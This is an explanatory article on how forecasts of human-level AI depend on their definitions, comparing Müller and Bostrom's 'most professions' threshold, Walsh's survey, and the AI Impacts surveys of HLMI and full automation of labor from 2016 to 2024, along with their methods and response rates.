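# High-level machine intelligence and full automation of occupations: how they are defined and why forecasts depend on the definition

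## What a forecast of human-level AI has to define

In a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2042. They gave the same chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

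Human-level AI is a loose name for machines that match or surpass people at work. AI Impacts asks researchers to forecast two such events: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is about tasks, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which is about occupations. It has asked about both since 2016, and 1,580 people who had published at leading AI venues answered the 2024 round, according to its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Other groups ask about similar-sounding events under other names. The forecast dates bear on how long regulators and developers have to deal with safety problems, so it matters exactly what each group of respondents had in mind.

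### The choices inside a definition

A definition of human-level AI has to specify whether it counts tasks or whole occupations. A truck driver steers along motorways, backs into loading bays, straps down the load, checks the brakes, fills in delivery papers and deals with customers. Someone who counts tasks scores each of these separately and may find that machines can do four of the six. Someone who counts occupations doesn't treat truck driving as automated until machines can do the whole job. Counting by task suits detailed measurement. For example, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers in each occupation do, and collected over 60,000 judgments from experienced workers on how well AI models handled them.

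A forecast also has to define how much of the work machines must be able to do. Suppose there are 100 tasks and machines master one a year. They can do "most" of the tasks in year 51, 90 percent in year 90 and "all" in year 100. If the last task takes an extra forty years, only the date for "all" changes. AI Impacts asks about all tasks and all occupations, but tells respondents to ignore aspects of work where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a broad term for AI that matches people across most cognitive work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", a lower threshold than "all".

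That wording appears in METR's *AGI*, a briefing on rival definitions from an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The definitions there also differ over which human the machine has to match. Filling in a tax return as well as the average taxpayer is easier than matching an accountant, and beating the best accountant in the country is harder still. A scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 runs from AI that matches unskilled people to AI that outperforms every skilled person, while METR reserves "AGI" for AI that works at expert level. Some researchers set a standard of quality without comparing AI to a human. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030, if recent trends persist, models will complete most text-based tasks with 88 to 97 percent success, where success means work of minimally sufficient quality. An expert standard for the same tasks would presumably give a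 later date.

A forecast also has to define whether machines must do the work more cheaply than people. A robot that folds shirts perfectly for ten dollars each can do the job, but a laundry has no reason to use it if people are cheaper. AI Impacts requires machines to do the work "better and more cheaply" than people, so this robot would not meet its definition, though it would meet one with no cost requirement.

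Whether a definition includes physical work also makes a large difference. An AI system may be able to diagnose a leak from a photograph but not replace the pipe. METR's definition covers only non-physical work, so it doesn't require the system to replace the pipe. AI Impacts' definition does, because it covers "every task", including the plumber's. Its surveys also include wiring a house as a separate milestone.

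Definitions also differ over whether one system must do everything, though they often don't state this explicitly. A clinic might use separate programs for appointments, X-rays and invoices, or a single system for all three. AI Impacts refers to "machines" in the plural, which seems to allow a collection of specialised systems. The EA Forum's entry *Artificial intelligence* describes AGI as AI that can generalise across domains, which fits a single versatile system better than a collection of narrow ones.

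Automating a job is feasible if engineers could build machines that do the work, whether or not anyone builds or uses them. Adoption means that machines actually do the work. Shops that installed self-service tills years ago, for example, still employ cashiers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who report the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" for both tasks and occupations. For the narrower milestones, they defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year, if it chose to.

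Use of AI can lag far behind its capability, even in jobs that AI suits well. Economists at the AI company Anthropic estimated that language models could in theory assist with 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, whereas actual use covered 33 percent, according to NDTV's *All Humans Will Become Unemployable*. Assisting with a task is less than doing it unaided, so the 94 percent does not measure how much of this work AI could take over. Some definitions of AGI require economic results as well as adoption. METR lists one that requires 100 billion dollars in profits and another that requires world output to grow by 10 percent. An AI system that could do everything would not meet either definition if nobody bought it.

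A forecast may also be conditional, which makes it less useful if the condition is likely to fail. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when answering the HLMI question, but not when answering the FAOL question. Suppose a respondent sees a 20 percent chance of such a disruption, believes it would rule out HLMI by 2050, and otherwise gives HLMI a 60 percent chance by that year. The respondent's answer to the HLMI question would be 60 percent, but without the condition it would be 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent.

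### From a belief to a curve

Once the event is defined, a forecaster still has to express uncertainty about when it will happen, usually by attaching probabilities to years. For example, a forecaster in 2026 might give a milestone a 10 percent chance of having happened by 2032, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2090. Her answers are three points on a cumulative distribution function, a curve that shows the probability that the milestone has happened by each year. The curve can flatten but never fall, because anything that has happened by 2045 has also happened by 2046.

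The 50 percent year is the year in which the forecaster's curve reaches 50 percent, here 2045. She thinks the event is as likely to happen by then as to happen later or not at all. This does not mean she expects it in 2045 itself, a year to which she may give a chance of only 2 or 3 percent. The 50 percent year also does not show how sure she is. Her curve takes 13 years to rise from 10 to 50 percent and another 45 to reach 90, but a second forecaster with the same 50 percent year could have a much steeper or flatter curve.

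Surveys often report dates for more than one probability. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence, as the survey defined it, a 50 percent chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. When a report gives only the 50 percent year, readers need to distinguish that percentage, which is the forecaster's confidence, from any percentage in the definition of the event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the milestone is an AI model that succeeds 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The 80 percent is part of the definition, so raising it would make the milestone stricter. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance of reaching the milestone by 2030. The median superforecaster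 (someone with an outstanding record at prediction) gave the same chance by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

A survey with hundreds of respondents has hundreds of such curves, each known only at a few points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) separates the processing into two steps, fitting a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves into one. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100 percent, to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability. They then averaged the curves to get an aggregate forecast. Newspapers quote the year in which this forecast reaches 50 percent.

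Both steps affect that date. A gamma curve always approaches 100 percent, so it cannot represent a respondent's view that the event may never happen. Averaging can produce a 50 percent year that matches no respondent's forecast. If one respondent gives the event a 90 percent chance by 2050 and another gives it 10 percent, the average curve reaches 50 percent in 2050, though their own 50 percent years may be in the 2030s and the 2090s.

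### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

Surveyors can collect points on a forecaster's probability curve in two ways. In a fixed-probabilities question, they give the probabilities and ask for the years by which the event has a 10, a 50 and a 90 percent chance of happening. In a fixed-years question, they give the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead in the AI Impacts surveys, and ask for the probability of the event by each. The imaginary forecaster whose 50 percent year is 2045 would answer 2032, 2045 and 2090 to the first question, and perhaps 22, 52 and 83 percent to the second if the years were 2036, 2046 and 2076. Both sets of answers lie on the same curve, so the format would make no difference for a perfectly consistent person.

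In practice, respondents' answers depend on the question format, and in AI Impacts' surveys the fixed-years format has produced later dates every time. Grace and colleagues therefore randomly assigned half the respondents to each format, kept each person on one format throughout to avoid confusion, and pooled the answers.

The two question formats also differ in how they produce the 50 percent year, the year by which a respondent gives the event a 50 percent chance of having happened. This difference matters most for distant events. Respondents to a fixed-probabilities question give that year directly, but with a fixed-years question the analyst has to estimate it by fitting a curve to the answers. If someone answers 2, 5 and 20 percent for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, the 50 percent year lies beyond the last year in the question, and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve the analyst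 chose.

### The stricter event is never the likelier one

Forecasts of different events are hard to compare, but probability theory supplies one firm rule. If event A cannot happen without event B, then A can never be more probable than B by any given year:

P(A by year *t*) ≤ P(B by year *t*), for every *t*.

A truck driver's whole job includes driving along a motorway, so machines that can do the whole job can also do the motorway driving. A forecaster therefore cannot consistently give the whole job a higher probability than motorway driving by the same date. If they think machines have a 30 percent chance of being able to drive a truck along a motorway by 2035, they can give the whole job at most 30 percent. It follows that the year by which they give the whole job a 50 percent chance must be the same as the year for motorway driving or later.

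Several of the choices above produce pairs of this kind. AI cannot perform all tasks before it can perform most of them, automation cannot be adopted before it is feasible, and a definition with a cost clause cannot be met before the same definition without one. In other pairs, neither definition implies the other. AI could match experts at every desk job while robots are still bad at plumbing, or it could match typical workers in most trades and offices while the best lawyers and mathematicians stay ahead. The rule does not determine which of these two events would come first.

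It also presupposes that both probabilities rest on the same assumptions, so a condition attached to only one of them weakens the comparison. If every panel member's forecasts satisfy the rule, the panel's average curves do too, provided the same people answer both questions. If two separate groups answer them, the stricter event can appear more likely just because the more optimistic people happened to get that question.

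The researchers' 50 percent year for occupations, 2098, is 56 years later than their year for tasks, 2042. This looks odd because an occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The year for occupations should then be no later than the year for tasks. Grace and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They called it surprising and did not know what accounts for it.

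### One acronym, several thresholds

HLMI is the label most likely to mislead. According to the EA Forum entry, Müller and Bostrom coined it for machines that could handle "most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person. AI Impacts uses it for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The two definitions differ in their unit of work, the share of work covered, the standard of human performance and whether cost counts, and AI Impacts' definition is at least as strict on each. By the rule on stricter events, a forecaster should give AI Impacts' HLMI no higher a probability by any year than Müller and Bostrom's, provided the same assumptions apply to both.

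Specialists also confuse the two definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, applies the "most human professions" wording to results from Grace and colleagues, whose respondents had answered the question about every task. Anyone who relied on the review would mistake a forecast of a very demanding event for a forecast of a much milder one.

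Some writers expand "HLMI" as "human-level machine intelligence" rather than "high-level machine intelligence", but "human-level" is itself ambiguous. The EA Forum entry distinguishes a strong sense, in which the AI matches people in each of the abilities that make up human intelligence, from a weak sense, in which strengths in some abilities can offset weaknesses in others. A date for HLMI therefore means little unless the forecast also states the threshold, whether that is most professions, every task, or a given percentage of tasks.

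## Most professions at the level of a typical human: Müller and Bostrom's definition

The "most professions" threshold comes from a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford, ran in 2012 and 2013. In his 2005 article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, had already set out the idea of judging AI by the jobs it can do.

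### Nilsson's employment test

The traditional standard for machine intelligence was the Turing test, which a machine passes if people conversing with it take it for a human. Nilsson proposed replacing it with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass by doing the jobs that humans ordinarily do. In a passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he also suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Machines that could do 300 of 1,500 jobs would be a fifth of the way to passing the test.

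Nilsson's Stanford lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) presented the employment test alongside Turing's and showed 22 jobs from a list of more than 1,500. They include financial examiner, computer programmer and geographer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. By a rough count, a system without a body could do about nine of the 22, so passing the test would require capable robots as well as capable software.

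Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He replied that humans do all of them, so human-level AI should too. Humanity as a whole does them all, but no single person can. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, suggested giving machines a vocational exam for each important job, and doubted that any one human could pass a long series of them. It still favoured the employment test as a working definition of AGI, because a general system could train itself in each skill much faster than a person. It ranked the test as apparently harder than holding a convincing 30-minute conversation, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or earning a university degree.

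Nilsson also based the test on whether machines could do people's jobs rather than whether they are actually used to do them, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

Nilsson was less consistent about how much work machines had to cover. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) takes its practical goal for AGI research from his article, quoting his statement that human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". His employment test, however, is based on jobs, and in his reply to the objection he defends including all of them. He also wanted general-purpose systems that could learn any job, rather than a special-purpose machine for each.

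### Why Müller and Bostrom coined a new term

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine intelligence that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They based the definition on what a system can do because it is unclear what intelligence is, or whether a single scale can measure it.

Müller and Bostrom explain that "human-level intelligence" is an elusive notion that many researchers resist. They also avoided "AGI", "singularity" and other existing terms, which might have tied the questionnaire to a particular camp. At the time, "AGI" was mainly the label of a small minority who wanted the field to return to building general intelligence. Other researchers might have dismissed a questionnaire about AGI, or based their answers on their opinion of that minority.

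The new term gave only limited protection against this. The letter to the most cited AI authors said that the answers would go into Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent critic of AI who had spoken at one of Müller's conferences, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. The term also did not stay separate from "human-level". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of 296 researchers, uses "HLMI" for both.

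### What "most" and "typical" let through

"Most" could mean anything from 51 percent upwards, and it could refer to the number of professions or of people who work in them. Müller and Bostrom later acknowledged that they should perhaps have specified both.

"Typical human" is just as loose. Most people cannot perform surgery, so a system that couldn't perform it either would match a typical member of the public. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of each profession, but they didn't specify this, and one expert replied that they could not tell what a typical human was. Even on that reading, a system only has to match ordinary practitioners, so the better half of the world's translators could still outperform it.

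The definition also sets no limit on cost. Suppose an economy has 100 professions, and an AI system can do 60 of them as well as the average practitioner, but at twice the cost of human staff. This system is an HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's sense, although no employer would save money by using it. It might not qualify if "most" refers to workers rather than professions, because those 60 professions could employ only 35 percent of the workforce.

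To meet AI Impacts' "every task" definition, the same system would have to master the tasks it cannot yet do in the other 40 professions, outperform human workers in the 60 it already handles, and cut its costs by more than half.

### Who answered, and what dates they gave

Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups and received 170 responses. They asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, assuming science continued without major disruption. They then asked how soon superintelligence might follow. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never". The table gives the median year for each group.

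| Group | Responses | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
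| All responses | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The 170 responses may represent fewer than 170 people because some researchers belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their answers once in each group.

The medians also leave out everyone who ticked "never". Seven people did so for the 50 percent year and 28 for the 90 percent year. If Müller and Bostrom had counted those 28 answers as later than any named year, the median would have fallen at about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, and the 90 percent year for the whole sample would have been 2075 or later.

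Some answers are hard to reconcile. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, partly to make people think about what it involves. Almost 18 percent ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only 4 percent ticked "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of existing. Either some sceptics skipped the question about dates, or they gave a year for HLMI after saying that no method would contribute to it.

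Respondents gave these estimates in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom posted the paper on a preprint server in August 2025, so it can look like a new survey in search results. The years by which the four groups gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving have all passed. That does not show that the respondents were wrong, because an event with a 10 percent chance of happening by a given year usually has not happened by then.

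### Too many AGI researchers?

Of the 170 responses, 72 came from people who had attended AGI conferences and only 29 from the list of most cited authors. The conference attendees also had the highest response rate, at 65 percent compared with 31 percent overall. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, argued that researchers who work on general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it early.

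The table partly supports him. The AGI attendees gave the earliest 50 and 90 percent years, though the Greek researchers gave the earliest 10 percent year. The 50 percent year is 2040 both for all responses combined and for the AGI attendees, eight to ten years earlier than for any other group. If each group counted equally, the average of the four medians would be 2047. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 2040 for the most cited authors instead of the paper's 2050, which hides their disagreement with the AGI attendees.

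Other evidence points in the same direction. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three conferences in 2018. Those at a joint meeting that included the annual AGI conference gave earlier dates than those at the two mainstream conferences. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compared predictions from AGI researchers with those from other AI researchers. The most optimistic members of the two groups differed by about five years, and the least optimistic differed by at least sixty.

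The objection shows that the 2040 figure depends heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom invited and who replied, but it doesn't show which group was right. People who expect general AI soon have more reason to work on it, so their optimism may have come before their expertise. They may also have thought about the question more than colleagues who build systems for reading mammograms.

Müller and Bostrom tried to check for bias by pressing 28 non-respondents from the philosophy conference and the list of most cited authors to answer. Three did, and all three gave an earlier year for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence than the mean for their group. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that three people are too few to support a conclusion.

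The AI researcher Oren Etzioni also doubted that Müller and Bostrom's sample represented the field. For MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016), he polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading professional body. He asked about superintelligence, a much higher threshold, and offered only four answers. Of the 80 fellows who replied, 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years", which in 2016 meant any time after 2041. That answer is consistent with reaching a 50 percent probability in 2050 or in 2150, so the poll could not refute the earlier survey. In a published reply, the AI researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell found the two sets of results similar, and Etzioni apologised, according to FHI, the Oxford institute where Müller and Bostrom worked.

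### Walsh's survey of experts and readers

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, used Müller and Bostrom's definition in a survey of larger groups in early 2017. He surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. For comparison, he collected 548 responses from readers of The Conversation, a news website, who had followed a link in an article about a poker-playing program.

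Walsh wanted to know whether people who were cautious in predicting HLMI were also cautious in predicting the automation of jobs. A 2013 Oxford study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at risk of automation within two decades. They extrapolated from 70 occupations that a small group of economists and machine learning researchers had labelled by hand, 37 of them as at risk. Walsh asked his respondents to label the same 70 occupations and then to say when they expected HLMI.

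| Group | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent | Occupations at risk, out of 70 (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | 31.1 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 | 29.0 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 | 36.5 |

The experts' median years for a 90 percent chance, 2109 and 2118, mean little more than "after 2100". Respondents chose from a list of options that ended with 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between them.

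Walsh's AI experts gave a 50 percent year of 2061, 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's whole sample, although Walsh had thought that recent advances in deep learning might bring the dates forward. The website readers gave 2039, almost the same as the 2040 from Müller and Bostrom's sample. The difference in samples probably explains part of the gap between 2040 and 2061, but not all of it, because even Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors had said 2050. The two surveys also offered different sets of answers, which may have affected the medians.

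Respondents who expected HLMI later tended to mark fewer occupations as at risk. Both groups of experts expected HLMI later than the readers did and marked fewer occupations. The difference in the number of occupations between the readers and each expert group was highly statistically significant, but the small difference between AI and robotics experts could have been due to chance.

The order of the questions may have strengthened the link. Everyone labelled the occupations first, and someone who has just marked only 20 of 70 jobs as at risk might hesitate to say that machines will soon be able to carry out most professions.

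The readers' answers are closely consistent. On average, they marked 52 percent of the occupations as at risk within two decades, or by about 2037, and gave a 50 percent chance of machines doing most professions by 2039. The experts marked 41 to 44 percent, less than half, and put HLMI in the 2060s. The comparison is only rough, because Frey and Osborne had picked the 70 occupations that were easy to label with confidence rather than a sample that represented the whole economy. An occupation "at risk" is also not certain to be automated.

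## Every task or every occupation: the AI Impacts surveys

Walsh kept Müller and Bostrom's threshold of most professions. A year before him, in 2016, AI Impacts had set a higher one, asking researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and when they would do so in every occupation. It repeated the questions in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In an AI Impacts *FAQ* responding to criticism of the surveys, Katja Grace, who leads them, writes that the paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

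### The two definitions, phrase by phrase

The task version, as Grace and colleagues print it, defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation version first defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, then defines FAOL as the point when all occupations are fully automatable.

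The definitions require machines to be "unaided", so a translation program that needs a person to correct its drafts does not qualify, even if the two together work ten times as fast as a translator alone. They don't specify how much human involvement counts as aid. Someone has to tell a machine what to do, and a hospital might want a doctor to sign off on the machine's diagnoses. A respondent who counts such involvement as aid will probably give a later date than one who considers it ordinary management, which human workers need too.

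"Every task" includes rare and unimportant tasks, but it is less clear whether it covers only tasks that people do in their jobs. The comparison with "human workers" suggests that it does, but the abstract of the 2023 results refers to "every possible task", which sounds broader.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 narrower tasks, including solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The aggregate forecast gave a 50 percent chance of machines doing this within 27 years, three years later than HLMI. These forecasts conflict if HLMI covers every possible task, because machines cannot do every task before they can do one of them. There is no conflict if HLMI covers only what human workers can do, since mathematicians had not solved those problems either. The difference may also be due to chance, because each respondent saw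 only four of the 39 tasks. For work that people already do, the forecasts were consistent with the HLMI date. Respondents expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, write a high-quality machine learning paper in 19 and prove publishable theorems in 22, all before HLMI.

The occupations version restates its threshold in a second sentence: "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task". Here "the task" means the whole occupation, so AI Impacts describes an occupation as a task.

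Neither version specifies whether it covers only work that exists today. A forecaster in 1900 would have thought of lamplighters but not programmers. New kinds of work will presumably appear before 2098, and people may be better at some of them at first. A respondent who includes future occupations therefore has reason to give a later date than one who considers only present ones.

"Better and more cheaply" means that a machine has to beat human workers on both quality and cost. Suppose a program keeps a company's accounts exactly as well as a bookkeeper, at a hundredth of the cost. Companies would buy it, but it would not meet the definition. In this respect, AI Impacts' threshold is higher than the one an employer would apply.

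It is also unclear which workers the machine has to outperform. Müller and Bostrom's "typical human" was vague, but it indicated a level of skill. For surgery, "human workers" could mean average surgeons or the best surgeon in the world. The cost comparison is unclear too, because wages differ between countries. A machine that picks fruit for five dollars an hour is cheaper than a worker in Denmark but not one in Malawi. Development costs may also matter. Few people restore church organs for a living, so a robot built only for that work might never recoup its development costs, even if it cost very little to run.

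Both versions tell respondents to ignore only the aspects of the work in which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as "being accepted as a jury member". Respondents should ignore the fact that courts accept only human jurors, but machines would still have to weigh the evidence better than people do. Acting and nursing are harder to classify, because many theatregoers would rather watch human actors and many patients would rather have a human nurse. One respondent might ignore these preferences as an intrinsic advantage of being human, while another might count them and conclude that machines will be worse at both jobs for a very long time.

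The instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" means a ban on driverless trucks would not delay either milestone. The instruction sets no time limit for building the machines, unlike the definition of feasibility for the 39 narrower tasks.

The two definitions also differ slightly in wording. HLMI requires that machines "can accomplish" every task, while FAOL requires only that they "could be built". Suppose that in 2040 engineers know how to build a robot plumber, the last machine still missing, but need five years to build it. Read literally, the definitions put FAOL in 2040 and HLMI in 2045, whereas respondents predict that HLMI will come first.

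AI Impacts has changed its survey questions very little between rounds. Its web page on the 2023 round, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), describes almost all the questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Grace reports the same for the whole series, apart from new questions and small updates to the descriptions of the narrower tasks. The opening of the HLMI definition varies slightly between publications, but the threshold is the same. The definition begins "Say we have" in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post that copied it from the project's website, whereas in the journal paper HLMI "is achieved when". Changes in the forecast dates between rounds should therefore reflect changes in what researchers believe, or in which researchers replied, rather than changes in the wording.

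### Who received which question

AI Impacts treats people as experts if they have recently published at a leading AI venue. In 2022 it invited people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and wrote to everyone from the six venues whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. This rule gives the organisers less room to choose whom they ask than Müller and Bostrom had with their four groups. It also produces a sample of people who write research papers rather than people who think about general intelligence.

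AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent to one version of the question. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 the FAOL question. The groups differed in size because AI Impacts assigned more respondents to questions that it considered more important or that would benefit more from a larger sample. People in the FAOL group first gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and for a fifth that they expected to be among the last to become automatable.

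Random assignment to groups of this size should spread optimists and pessimists fairly evenly, so chance is unlikely to explain a difference of several decades between the two groups. But nobody gave a date for both HLMI and FAOL, so the survey cannot show whether a researcher who saw the two questions side by side would still give FAOL a much later date.

Before sending out the survey, AI Impacts tested the questions on people who explained aloud what they thought each question meant and how they were choosing an answer. Such testing can reveal a sentence that people misread, but it cannot remove every ambiguity from a phrase as broad as "every task".

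### The dates from four surveys

The table gives the aggregate forecasts. The dates for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the fourth come from Portfolio. A dash means that neither the main text of Grace and colleagues' papers nor Portfolio's report gives the year.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 10 percent | HLMI, 50 percent | FAOL, 10 percent | FAOL, 50 percent |
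|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | – | 2061 | before 2037 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | – | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | – | 2042 | – | 2098 |

Other sources give different years for two of these forecasts. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, which Portfolio still uses. Grace and colleagues later moved it to 2060 after small changes to their code and data cleaning. The original paper on the 2016 survey put FAOL 122 years in the future, which would be 2138, but Grace and colleagues now give 2136. Neither correction matters much, because the forecasts have moved by decades.

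The 50 percent year for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. AI Impacts ran the 2022 survey from June to early August, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey in October, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The obvious explanation is that these systems impressed the researchers.

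The 2023 survey also drew on six venues instead of two, which could have changed the result on its own. However, Grace and colleagues found that the 58 percent of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample. They also used Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the most extreme answers, to check whether the shift could be due to chance. Among respondents to the fixed-probabilities format, the shift was statistically significant for HLMI (*p* = 0.0001) and FAOL (*p* = 0.0052).

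Respondents in 2023 expected the broader milestones much earlier than respondents in 2022 had, but forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 of these tasks in both years. The forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was only one year earlier. Respondents expected AI to do most of these tasks within a decade, so those forecasts had less room to move earlier than a forecast 38 years away.

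Researchers' forecast for HLMI has moved earlier in every round, but their forecast for FAOL has not. The 50 percent year for FAOL moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023 and another 18 years earlier in 2024. Most of the other forecasts that Grace and colleagues could trace back to 2016 had moved later by 2023. Of the 18 narrower tasks they compared with the first survey, 15 had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 rounds. So did truck driving, surgery and retail sales, while AI research moved earlier.

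The gap between the years in which HLMI and FAOL reach a 50 percent probability has varied too. It was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. At the 10 percent level, the gap in 2023 was only ten years, from 2027 to 2037. The researchers as a group thus gave some chance to both milestones happening soon, and the two forecasts differ mainly in how quickly the probability rises after that.

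Grace and colleagues also estimated indirectly when AI would reach human-level performance. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and extrapolated at the same speed. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The method is crude because it assumes that progress will not speed up, and because human level in one area, such as computer vision, is a much lower threshold than human level at every task.

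The aggregate dates hide wide disagreement among respondents, who seem to have been aware of it. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Forty-four percent answered "not much", 46 percent "a moderate amount" and 10 percent "a lot". Adamczewski, who reanalysed the data, recommends quoting at least two points on the curve instead of the 50 percent year alone.

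### The newest dates are from December 2024

In October 2025, Grace was still saying that the results of the 2024 survey were coming soon. Portfolio dates their publication to September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered, and news reports at that time presented the results as new. The answers show what published researchers thought before companies released the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

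A survey today might well produce earlier dates, as the previous two rounds did. According to Grace and colleagues, the median forecast on the website Metaculus for a differently defined form of general AI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. But the size of any change is hard to guess, because AI also improved a great deal between 2016 and 2022, and the date for HLMI moved by only one year.

The age of the answers also affects how far away the milestone seems. Portfolio calculates that the time until HLMI shrank from 45 years in the first survey to 18 in the fourth. The 18 years are counted from 2024, so for someone reading the result in late 2026, the forecast date of 2042 is 16 years away.

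By AI Impacts' own count, the 2023 round of its survey had almost 1,200 more respondents than the 2024 round, though its website describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

### Do the respondents speak for the field?

The response rate for the AI Impacts surveys fell from 17 percent in 2022 to 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. It had been somewhat higher in 2016. In 2024, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. Almost a quarter of these came from people it had invited by mistake, and removing them left 1,580.

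A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, but the bias can then be large. Suppose the 10 percent who replied in 2024 give HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2042, while the other 90 percent would have given it 40 percent. The average for everyone invited would then be 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 40, or 41 percent, and the 50 percent year would be later than 2042. Critics of the surveys suspect such a difference, because researchers who think human-level AI is a fantasy or its dangers are exaggerated may not bother to answer questions about it.

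Grace replies that 15 percent is normal or even high for such a survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 percent, but suggested expecting about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which recruited people in a similar way, had a response rate of 4 percent. AI Impacts therefore did about as well as other surveys, but the people who ignored its invitation might still have given different dates.

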